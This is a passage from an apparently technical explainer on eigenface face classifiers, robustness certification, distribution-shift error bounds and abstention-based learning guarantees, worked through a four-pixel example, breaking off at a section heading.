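# Why formal guarantees about face classifiers are hard to prove, and what robustness certification offers

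## How an eigenface classifier works and what could be guaranteed about it

A face classifier is a program that receives a photograph of a face and returns a name. Engineers usually judge one by running it on photographs of people whose names they know and counting the mistakes. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the program behaves in a stated way on every image in an exactly described set, including images that nobody has taken. Robustness certification is the part of machine learning research that produces such proofs, almost always to show that limited changes to an image cannot change the program's answer.

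The eigenface method dates from around 1990 and is one of the simplest usable face classifiers. Nobody would build a new system on it. Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, asked the field to retire the method, which he and Alex Pentland had developed at MIT, because more robust methods had long overtaken it. It is still worth studying because almost all of its arithmetic is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a reader can check proofs about it by hand.

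### From pixels to eigenfaces

A grey-scale photograph is a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. Joining the rows end to end turns the photograph into a single list of numbers, called a vector. A 128 by 128 pixel photograph becomes a list of 16,384 numbers, which is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Most points in that space correspond to images that look like television static. Upright, centred faces share roughly the same layout, so they occupy a small part of the space, and the eigenface method assumes that a flat surface of few dimensions passes close to all of them.

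Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, tested this on 115 photographs. They recruited students walking by at Brown University, lined up each face using a cross-hair through the pupils and the midline, and rescaled the brightness so that the cheeks matched. About 40 numbers per face were then enough to reconstruct a picture, cropped to the eyes and nose, to within roughly 3% of the original. They had deliberately chosen a uniform group of smooth-skinned white men, mostly undergraduates. The error was 7.8% for a face from outside the group, photographed under deliberately poor lighting.

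That experiment concerned describing faces compactly. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, turned the description into a classifier. Take $M$ training photographs as vectors $x_1, \dots, x_M$. Their average is the mean face,

$$m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_i,$$

and each photograph differs from it by $d_i = x_i - m$. The covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_i d_i^{T}$$

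records how pixels vary together. Its entry for pixels $j$ and $k$ is positive when the two tend to be brighter than average in the same photographs, and negative when one tends to be bright where the other is dark.

Principal component analysis first finds the direction along which the training faces vary most, which is the unit vector $u_1$ that maximizes the average of $(u_1^{T} d_i)^2$. Each later vector $u_k$ does the same among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $C$, meaning that $C u_k = \lambda_k u_k$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the training faces along $u_k$. Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so we can display it as an image. It is called an "eigenface" because the image looks like a ghostly face.

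For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, $C$ is a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, which was too large for the computers of the time. Both papers avoid this problem with the same algebra. If the differences $d_i$ are the columns of a matrix $D$, then $C = \frac{1}{M}DD^{T}$. Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector of the much smaller matrix $D^{T}D$, so that $D^{T}D\,v = \mu v$. Multiplying both sides by $D$ gives $DD^{T}(Dv) = \mu\,(Dv)$, so $Dv$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix. With 16 training photographs, the computer only has to find the eigenvectors of a 16 by 16 matrix, which give at most 15 useful eigenfaces.

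To recognise someone, the program keeps the few eigenfaces with the largest eigenvalues and projects the new image, the probe $x$, onto them:

$$w_k = u_k^{T}(x - m).$$

The resulting short list of weights $w$ represents the photograph. The program stores a gallery containing one weight vector $g_p$ for each known person $p$, averaged over one or more photographs of that person. It computes the Euclidean distance $\lVert w - g_p \rVert$ for every $p$ and returns the nearest person, or "unknown" if the smallest distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

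Projection discards any part of an image orthogonal to the eigenfaces, so many images share the same weights, and most of them look nothing like a face. Turk and Pentland therefore added a second check, the distance between the probe and its reconstruction $m + \sum_k w_k u_k$. A large distance means the image is probably not a face, whichever gallery vector is nearest.

### A classifier with four pixels

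In a small example, each photograph has four pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the gallery holds two people. Person A's photograph is $(0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ and person B's is $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$.

The mean face is a uniform grey, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting it leaves $d_A = (0.3, 0.1, -0.1, -0.3)$ for A, and exactly the opposite for B. The two minus signs cancel in the covariance matrix, so

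$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_A d_A^{T} + d_B d_B^{T}\right) = d_A d_A^{T}.$$

All the variation lies along $d_A$, and there is only one eigenface. Scaled to length one it is

$$u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\,(3, 1, -1, -3),$$

with eigenvalue 0.2. The weight of a probe $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ is

$$w = u^{T}(x - m) = \frac{3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4}{\sqrt{20}}.$$

Subtracting the mean face does not change a probe's weight, because the mean face is uniform and the entries of $u$ add up to zero. A's weight is $2/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.447, and B's is the same with a minus sign, so a probe is nearer to A exactly when its weight is positive. Dividing by $\sqrt{20}$ does not affect the sign, so the classifier answers A if $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$ is positive and B if it is negative.

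The probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ scores $2.1 + 0.6 - 0.4 - 0.9 = 1.4$, so the answer is A. A's own photograph scores 2 and B's scores $-2$. The probe's weights lie 0.134 from A's and 0.760 from B's.

The image $(0.8, 0, 1, 0)$ also scores 1.4, although its middle pixels are very different from A's. Only the second check distinguishes it from the probe, because the probe is about 0.04 away from its reconstruction and this image is about 0.86 away from its own.

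### What Turk and Pentland measured

Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people under every combination of three head orientations, three head sizes and three lighting conditions, for a total of 27 photographs per person. They stored each photograph at six resolutions, which brought the database to over 2,500 images. They computed seven eigenfaces from a training set of one image per person, all under the same conditions, and had the program identify the person in every image in the database. They repeated this with various training sets. In the first experiment the threshold was effectively infinite, so the program had to give a name each time. In the second they tightened the threshold so the program could label a face "unknown".

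| What differs from the training images | Correct when forced to name someone | "Unknown" answers needed to reach 100% accuracy | Correct when 20% of answers are "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Head orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

Guessing among 16 people would succeed about 6% of the time, so even the lowest accuracy in the table is better than chance. It also makes sense that accuracy is higher when only the lighting changes than when the size of the head changes. Neighbouring pixels still brighten and darken together when the lamp moves, but when the head grows or shrinks in the frame, each pixel covers a different part of the face.

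The 96% figure is limited evidence of how well the program recognizes faces, because it covers only three lighting arrangements in one laboratory. Turk and Pentland acknowledge that the background made up a significant part of each image, so the program may have matched some of the room along with the face. Every image in the database showed one of the 16 people the program had trained on.

### Fixed lists, strangers and claimed identities

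That last restriction matters because "face recognition" covers several tasks. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, describe the ones that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses in its evaluations. In closed-set identification the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery, and the program only has to pick which one. In open-set identification the person may be a stranger, so the program must also decide whether it knows the face at all. In verification someone claims an identity, and the program compares the probe with the gallery entry for that identity and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. (Verification in this sense has nothing to do with formal verification, the proving of properties of programs.)

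A face classifier can mistake a stranger for an enrolled person, an error that a test using only enrolled people cannot measure. An open-set test, which includes strangers, has to measure both how often the program correctly names enrolled people and how often a stranger's best match clears the similarity threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so they cannot be optimised independently. The 1991 experiments included no strangers. Every face the program labelled "unknown" belonged to someone it should have recognised, and the table has no figure for how often it would have accepted a stranger.

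This was less of an oversight than it may seem. Turk recalls that the project began with Arbitron, a company that wanted a television set-top box to record who was watching. The box had to tell apart a handful of family members and friends, seen mostly from the front. Unlike a door lock, it was unlikely to face anyone trying to deceive it.

The guarantee to be proved also depends on the task. In closed-set identification, it concerns which gallery vector is nearest, while in verification it concerns whether a similarity stays on one side of a threshold. The four-pixel rule is closed-set because it has no "neither" output, so it labels any stranger A or B unless the score is exactly zero.

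Current systems do the same comparisons with a different projection. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, trace the change from eigenfaces to deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs how to reduce an image to a short vector, its embedding. A typical example is the network in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, which turns a face of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a program identifies someone by ranking the gallery by cosine similarity to the probe's embedding, and verifies a claim by applying a threshold to a single similarity. Cosine similarity is the product $e_1 \cdot e_2$ of two embeddings of length one. Since $\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,e_1 \cdot e_2$ for such vectors, the most similar embedding is also the nearest one,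 as *ScoreShield* (2026) notes. The comparison has therefore hardly changed since 1991, but the projection, once a single matrix multiplication, is now a long chain of nonlinear operations. On the hard images in *UFPR-PEs*, with heavy occlusion, low resolution and faces in profile, similarity between photographs of the same person still drops so far that it overlaps widely with the similarity between strangers.

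### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a face classifier "verified" or "reliable" could mean that the code computes what its designers intended, that its average error is low, that small changes to one particular image don't change its answer, or that its answer is always right. Each claim needs different evidence, and some can be true of the four-pixel classifier while others are false.

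**The code computes what was intended.** One could prove that, for every input, the four-pixel program returns A exactly when $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$ is positive. This would rule out coding errors such as a swapped index or a wrong sign. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give a proof of this type for a larger program, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. They also describe a flaw in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues, which was meant to certify that a network's answers were stable. It approved any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change can break such a tie. Tobler et al. confirmed that an attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that produces all zeros, which the faulty program will then certify as robust against changes of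 any size. In the four-pixel program, a uniformly grey image produces a similar tie, with a score of exactly zero. Proving the code correct would not show that the formula is a good way to tell A from B.

**The average error is low.** This is a statistical claim about a collection of images, and the 96% is one example. Kim and colleagues quote a much stronger result from a US government test that matched border photographs against 12.4 million visa photographs. The leading systems failed to find an enrolled traveller in 0.13% of searches. At that rate, a million searches would still produce about 1,300 misses, and the rate can't be used to predict which searches will fail.

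**The answer is stable near one image.** Here the claim concerns a single probe $x$ and a set of altered versions of it. In the definition of Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ for a size of change $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

A certificate is a proof that this holds. For the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$, if no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the score can fall by at most $0.1 \times (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.8$. That leaves it at 0.6 or more, so the answer stays A. Testing images one by one could not prove this, because the set contains infinitely many.

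A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and Leino's faulty routine was unsound in this sense. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Brau and colleagues' definition of completeness includes producing a counterexample whenever the property fails.

A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a crude verifier for the four-pixel rule might treat every coefficient as if it were as large as 3. For changes of up to 0.1, it bounds the fall in the score by $0.1 \times 12 = 1.2$ and correctly certifies the probe. For changes of up to 0.15, its bound is 1.8, which is more than the score of 1.4, so it reports "unknown". But the score can actually fall by at most 1.2 for changes of this size, so the answer is stable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out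 that a missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a weakness. It describes the usual practice as using the prediction when the certificate succeeds and abstaining otherwise.

Being stable and being easy to certify are also separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the linear classifier as an example. An exact formula gives the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes, so a certificate is always available, but if the scores are close together, it covers only tiny changes.

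**The answer is always right.** None of the guarantees above establishes this. Suppose that the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ is a photograph of B, with a lamp on one side and a shadow on the other. The four numbers are the same, so the score is still 1.4 and the one-line proof still holds. It now certifies that the program will identify B as A for every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The proof uses the rule and the pixel values, but not the identity of the person in the photograph. Brau and colleagues describe such a model as one that "remains confidently wrong" throughout a neighbourhood. To certify correctness, they note, the program would need access to the true answer while it runs, and no current approach comes close to that.

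The same gap exists when someone has tampered with the image beforehand. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, observes that both attacked and clean images can have certificates, so a certificate does not help to tell them apart. It also warns of "security theater". That criticism seems fair of anyone who presents a certificate as an attack detector, but it is not an objection to the proof, which is not meant to detect attacks.

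Nobody claimed that the eigenface method always gives the right answer. Turk and Pentland wrote in 1991 that a sudden large change, such as a disguise or new facial hair, would fool the method, as it fools people who are not looking closely. Turk later explained that this was because the method could not distinguish a change of lighting, pose, expression or covering from a change of identity. In the four-pixel case, for example, a low value of $x_4$ counts in favour of A, but the program cannot determine whether the pixel is dark because of the face or because of a shadow.

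To measure correctness as well, researchers use labelled test images and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier both identifies correctly and can certify at a stated size of change. Each certificate is a proof about one image and all versions of it within that size of change. The percentage is a test result, and how much it implies for new photographs depends on how closely they resemble the test set.

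## What accuracy on the training distribution proves

The training distribution is the source of a classifier's training images, and it produces each possible image with a fixed probability. Engineers usually set aside some images from this source, train the classifier on the rest, and report how often it is right on the ones they set aside. This held-out test supports a precise mathematical statement about the classifier's accuracy on later photographs only if they come from the same distribution.

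### An error-free test

Let $p$ be the share of images from the distribution that the classifier gets wrong. If the $n$ test images are independent draws, the chance that it gets all of them right is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$ this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497.$$

A classifier that errs on at least 0.1% of images has less than a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 images without a mistake. An engineer who observes an error-free run of that length can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

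Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for other values of $n$ gives a limit of roughly $3/n$, so it takes about three million images without a mistake to show that the error rate is below one in a million. Mistakes raise the limit, to about 0.26% for three errors in 3,000 images.

The calculation uses no facts about how the classifier works, so it applies equally to eigenfaces and to a deep network. It requires that the engineers fixed the classifier before the test, because picking the best of many versions by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is. It also requires that the draws are independent. Turk and Pentland's images were not independent, since they showed only 16 people. If a particular face is difficult for the program to recognise, the program will probably fail on many images of that face. In the extreme case where it either always or never recognises a given person, the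 sample size is effectively 16. An error-free run would then be compatible with failure on up to 17% of people, because $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$.

### Images of a kind the test left out

Suppose that the 3,000 test images had no errors, but 5% of the images the classifier meets in use are of a kind that the test did not contain, such as faces behind sunglasses. The test places no limit on the error rate for those, so it could be 100%. The total error rate can then be as high as

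$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.1\%,$$

which is about 50 times the limit from the test. Collecting more test images of the old kind would shrink only the first term.

The four-pixel classifier can reach this worst case. Suppose the test images of A and B match their gallery photographs, except that each pixel may vary by up to 0.05. The score $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$ then stays within 0.4 of 2 for A and of $-2$ for B, so the classifier makes no errors in testing. In use, however, a side lamp sometimes raises the first two pixels by 0.4 and lowers the last two by 0.4. B's photograph becomes $(0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4)$, which scores 1.2, and still at least 0.8 after the small variations, so the classifier always answers A. If 5% of live images show B under this lamp, the error rate rises from zero in testing to exactly 5% in use.

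A difference of this sort between the test images and the live ones is called distribution shift. The standard bound on the damage goes back to Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2006, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe its ingredients. Call the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$, and let $C$ be the class of rules from which the engineers chose their classifier $h$, for example all linear rules on four pixels. In one common form, the bound is

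$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{disc}(P, Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error rate on the old distribution, which a held-out test can estimate. The second is a divergence, which measures how differently the two distributions can make a pair of rules disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q) = \max_{f, f' \in C} \left| \Pr_{x \sim Q}[f(x) \ne f'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim P}[f(x) \ne f'(x)] \right|.$$

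The third is the best joint error, the smallest total that any single rule in the class achieves on the two distributions together:

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in C} \left( \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \mathrm{err}_Q(f) \right).$$

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a new image, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_Q(f^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on $Q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on $P$ by at most the divergence. On $P$ they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_P(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

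In the side-lamp example, the first term is zero. The linear rule that answers A when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ is positive classifies every image correctly, with or without the lamp, because the lamp's effects on its score cancel, so $\lambda$ is also zero. This rule and the original one agree on every test image and disagree on every lamp-lit image of B, so the divergence is 5%. The bound is therefore 5%, equal to the error rate.

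The divergence depends only on images, not names, so in principle we can estimate it from unlabelled photographs. But Klivans and colleagues note that every known algorithm for computing it takes exponential time, even for linear rules.

The best joint error, $\lambda$, is a more basic problem because it depends on who is in the new photographs. Another lamp might change B's pixels by $(0.6, 0.2, -0.2, -0.6)$, making them identical to A's. If half of the live images look like A's and half like B's, as in the test, but a tenth of those that look like A's show B under this lamp, the program is wrong on 5% of live images. The test error is still zero, and so is the divergence, because the test and live collections are indistinguishable. In the bound, that whole 5% is $\lambda$. Measuring $\lambda$ would require establishing who appears in a sample of live photographs, and anyone who has done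 that can count the classifier's errors without the bound.

### Measured failures under changed light and coverings

Results on faces suggest that the side lamp is a realistic worry. Pararajasingham (2026), in *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection*, trained an eigenface classifier on 115 people from three public databases. It was right on 76.5% of 200 frontal faces, 70.3% of 37 faces with mixed changes of appearance, and only 38% of 50 faces in dark surroundings. With only 50 images, the true rate in dark surroundings could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 53%, but even 53% is well below the result for frontal faces. The classifier also labels a face "fake" if its distance from everyone in the gallery exceeds a threshold, and the 38% figure doesn't show how many errors were faces rejected this way and how many were wrong names.

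The same experiment suggests that brightness was the cause. Pararajasingham replaced the raw pixels with a description of local edge directions, which change little when a whole image gets darker. Accuracy on dark faces rose to 86%, with the same principal component analysis and nearest-neighbour comparison.

Deep networks do much better, but their errors also multiply. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, tested 19 open-source models on 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity pictures. The models had to decide whether both photographs in a pair showed the same person, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers then altered the photographs by computer in 30 ways, each at five strengths. Four of the models made the following percentages of wrong decisions, averaged over the five strengths:

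| Alteration | AdaFace (2022) | TopoFR (2024) | FaceNet (2015) | MobileNet-v2 (small network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.22 |
| Contrast | 0.90 | 5.25 | 15.36 | 16.07 |
| Random blocks covering the face | 1.57 | 1.90 | 6.26 | 12.37 |
| Added fringe and glasses | 0.69 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 4.97 |
| Black and white specks | 12.87 | 29.30 | 23.26 | 33.11 |

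AdaFace was the most accurate model on average, but it made four times as many mistakes when faces had a fringe and glasses, and nine times as many when blocks covered parts of the face. The blocks caused only a small drop in accuracy, from 99.8% to 98.4%, but at an entry gate that would mean nine times as many people wrongly turned away or let in.

AdaFace and TopoFR are almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs, so a held-out test gives no reason to prefer either. On photographs with altered contrast, TopoFR makes nearly six times as many mistakes as AdaFace. Kang and colleagues found across all 19 models that accuracy on clean photographs was only weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones. It was much more strongly related to accuracy on photographs with changes in appearance, such as age, expression and accessories.

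These alterations are synthetic, and for some of them the editing software may itself reduce accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a generative model to make faces older or younger, open or close their eyes and mouths, and turn their heads. AdaFace lost between 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points in each of these eight cases. Opening someone's eyes should do less damage than ageing them, so much of that loss probably comes from passing the photograph through the generative model. The blocks, glasses and contrast changes don't have this problem, although a grey rectangle only roughly imitates a scarf.

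In the same paper, Kang and colleagues tested general-purpose models that handle both text and images on corrupted photographs. GPT-4o mini was right 98.98% of the time, but the test was probably too small to show whether it is better than AdaFace. The four percentages reported for such models all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 98, which suggests a test of about that size, and one error in 98 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

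Engineers can add missing kinds of image to the test, but they cannot cover them all. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2020) lists sunglasses, scarves, masks, hats, hair, hands, random objects, faces partly out of frame and extreme lighting. Because a covering can have any size and shape and sit anywhere on the face, the survey concludes that it is not feasible to collect training images of every possibility. The same is true of test images. A broader test would miss a smaller share of the images the classifier receives in use, but nobody knows how large the remaining share is.

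### Guarantees for arbitrary images, with abstention

The commercial services in the OODFace tests could also return no answer. With random blocks over the face, Tencent's service detected no face in 40% of cases and was right on 98.8% of the rest. iFLYTEK's service returned no answer in 30% of cases and was still wrong on 13% of the rest. Both services returned no answer because a face detector failed, and detecting a face in an image does not guarantee an accurate answer.

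*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of abstaining that comes with a guarantee. The classifier either answers correctly or abstains, apart from a small share of errors. This holds when the live images come from any distribution, and a version of it holds when an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier picks them, including images with accessories designed to fool it.

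The underlying idea is to abstain where two rules that both fit the training data disagree. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, presents the simplest form. The program takes one new image and looks for two rules in the class that fit all the training images but disagree on the new one. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. Otherwise, every rule in the class that fits the training data gives the same answer, and that answer is correct if the true labelling is one of the rules in the class.

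In the four-pixel example, the original rule and $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ both fit the training images. The first labels the lamp-lit image of B as A and the second labels it as B, so the program abstains. Both label the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ as A, though another pair of rules that fit the training images might still give it different labels.

This simple rule abstains far too often. Consider linear rules on 16,384 pixels, with fewer training photographs than pixels. For almost any new photograph, there are two linear rules that fit all the training data but give different answers, so the program would hardly ever answer. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Jyrki Kivinen that achieving zero errors with few abstentions can require an exponential number of training examples, even for classes as simple as rectangles and with no distribution shift. The lecture notes also restrict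 the attacker to distributions close to the original one, which the 2020 theorem does not do.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at a whole batch of live images at once, without their names. Their algorithm, called Rejectron, handles two possible answers and works as follows, given $n$ labelled training images and $n$ unlabelled live ones:

1. Find a rule $h$ in the class with the fewest errors on the training images.
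2. Find another rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training images and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the live images that are still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, abstain from now on wherever $h$ and $c$ disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on every image that remains.

To carry out step 2, the algorithm maximises the share of accepted live images on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, minus $n+1$ times the share of training images on which they disagree. A disagreement on just one training image lowers this difference by $(n+1)/n$, which is more than disagreement on the entire live batch could add.

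In the lamp example with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the algorithm starts with the original rule as $h$ and can choose $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ as $c$. The two rules disagree on 5% of the batch, so the algorithm abstains on those images, which include every lamp-lit image of B. Its remaining answers are all correct.

Few errors remain when the algorithm stops, because the true labelling fits the training images and is therefore a candidate for $c$. If $h$ were wrong on accepted images making up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true labelling would disagree with $h$ on all of those images, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

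The algorithm never abstains on a training image, because every $c$ agrees with $h$ on all of them. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a small number of rules from the class therefore describes the accepted region completely. If a region with such a short description contains all $n$ training images, it very probably contains most other images from the training distribution too.

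To state the theorem we need a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on $k$ numbers it is $k + 1$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of live images that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and the share of images from the training distribution on which it abstains is at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

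$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8 d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For linear rules on four pixels, $d$ is 5. With 3,000 training images, 3,000 live ones and $\delta = 5\%$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 36%, which gives a useless error limit of 71%. With a million of each, the limits are 4.8% for errors and 2.4% for abstentions. For linear rules on a 128 by 128 pixel photograph, bringing $\varepsilon^*$ down to 1% takes about 33 billion training images. The constants in the theorem are probably larger than necessary, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

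An engineer could shrink $d$ by applying the rules to seven eigenface weights, as Turk and Pentland did, with the eigenfaces computed beforehand from other photographs. This lowers $d$ to 8 and the 33 billion images to about 11 million. But the class is then less likely to contain the true labelling, because a linear rule on seven numbers would have to separate the two people in any lighting and with any scarf covering part of the face.

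The classifier's abstention rate on live images is at most its rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. If 5% of live images are of a new kind, the distance adds at most five percentage points to this limit. If everybody puts on a mask, the distance may be close to 100%, and the classifier may abstain on everyone without violating the guarantee.

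Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and prepared two live batches in which half the images were ordinary. The other half was thousands of near-copies of a few letters the classifier had misread in one batch, and capitals in the other. SelectiveNet, an earlier network that decides whether to abstain without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 76.8% on the batch with near-copies and 0.8% on the one with capitals. A misread letter can look ordinary, and only the thousands of copies reveal it. The simplified version trained a second classifier to tell training images from live ones and abstained on those that looked live. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors on both batches and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. This shows that seeing the batch helps, but the experiment did not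 run the full algorithm that the theorem covers.

The whole proof depends on the premise that the true labelling is one of the rules in the class. For faces, this means that a rule of the chosen form can determine from the pixels who is in the photograph, and that the same rule applies in use. The lamp that gives B the pixel values of A violates the premise. Rejectron would detect nothing unusual in that batch, because the images are the same as before, and would name B as A in 5% of cases. The premise also fails for a stranger if the only possible answers are A and B, although using "A" and "not A" would avoid that problem.

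Small violations also weaken what can be guaranteed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on each distribution, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta = 1\%$.

They also warn against using abstention to make up for a poor training set. Commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A version that can abstain might refuse to classify dark-skinned people far more often, which would also harm them. Collecting more varied photographs is a better remedy.

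### Learning methods that test for distribution shift

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest training errors. This is computationally intractable for many simple classes of rules, so later work has looked for faster methods. In the framework that Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2023, the program either rejects the entire live batch or accepts it and returns a classifier with a guaranteed low error rate on the live distribution. The program must accept with high probability when the live images have the same distribution as the training images, which prevents it from always rejecting.

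One of their methods compares averages. The program computes the average of each pixel, of each product of two pixels, and so on up to a chosen number of factors, and rejects the batch if any average differs too much from its value on the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. In the side-lamp example, the average of the second pixel rises from 0.500 to 0.515. Over 3,000 images, random variation would typically move that average by only about 0.002, so the program would easily detect the lamp's effect.

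This works because, for suitable classes of rules, a polynomial that fits the training images well also fits the live ones when the averages of the two sets match. The method assumes nothing about the live images, but the training images must follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extended the approach from linear rules and decision trees to neural networks, with a fast algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The paper's results also require a training distribution that does not produce extreme values too often. Face recognisers have many more layers, and there is no particular reason to expect photographs of faces to follow a Gaussian.

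The assumption about the training distribution is hard to remove. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this assumption, rejecting whole batches is computationally no easier than abstaining on single images. The proof starts with a program that rejects batches. Each rejection reveals a difference between training and live images, which the proof uses to divide the space of images into regions. The process continues until the program accepts every region that still contains a substantial mix of live and training images. The resulting classifier abstains on regions that contain almost only live images and answers elsewhere.

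A fast method for linear rules that assumes nothing about the training distribution would therefore also solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades and that most researchers consider intractable. Klivans and colleagues found one way around this in the same 2026 paper, by letting the program request the correct label of any image before it sees the live batch. For faces, the program would have to ask who appears in images that nobody ever photographed, and that question may have no answer.

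The most detailed guarantee so far for cases where no rule is perfect comes from Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their method repeatedly looks for a set of images that is much more common in the live batch than in the training data, and abstains on it. They split the best joint error $\lambda$ into the part that the best joint rule incurs on the training distribution, $\lambda_{\text{train}}$, and the part that it incurs on the live one, $\lambda_{\text{test}}$. If the classifier may abstain on a share $\eta$ of the training distribution ($\eta$ is now an abstention rate), the share of live images that it accepts and gets wrong is at most

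$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \min_{f \in C} \mathrm{err}_P(f)\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where more data and computing time can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. If both quantities in the brackets are 0.1% and $\eta$ is 5%, the middle term is 4%. Allowing more abstentions would lower it.

Abstaining more often does not reduce $\lambda_{\text{test}}$. When the lamp makes B's pixels identical to A's, the middle term is zero and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ is the full 5%. To abstain on those photographs of B, the method would also have to abstain on every ordinary photograph of A.

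## Why "never misclassifies" resists formal statement

The guarantees in the previous section all failed when a lamp gave B the pixel values of A. A better learning method would fail there too, because the problem is the claim that the engineers want to prove. In the four-pixel example, a few lines of arithmetic can settle most precise statements about the classifier. But "it never misclassifies A or B" is precise only once someone has defined which images show A and which show B. If the definition allows for every shadow and covering, the statement is false.

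### Which images show A?

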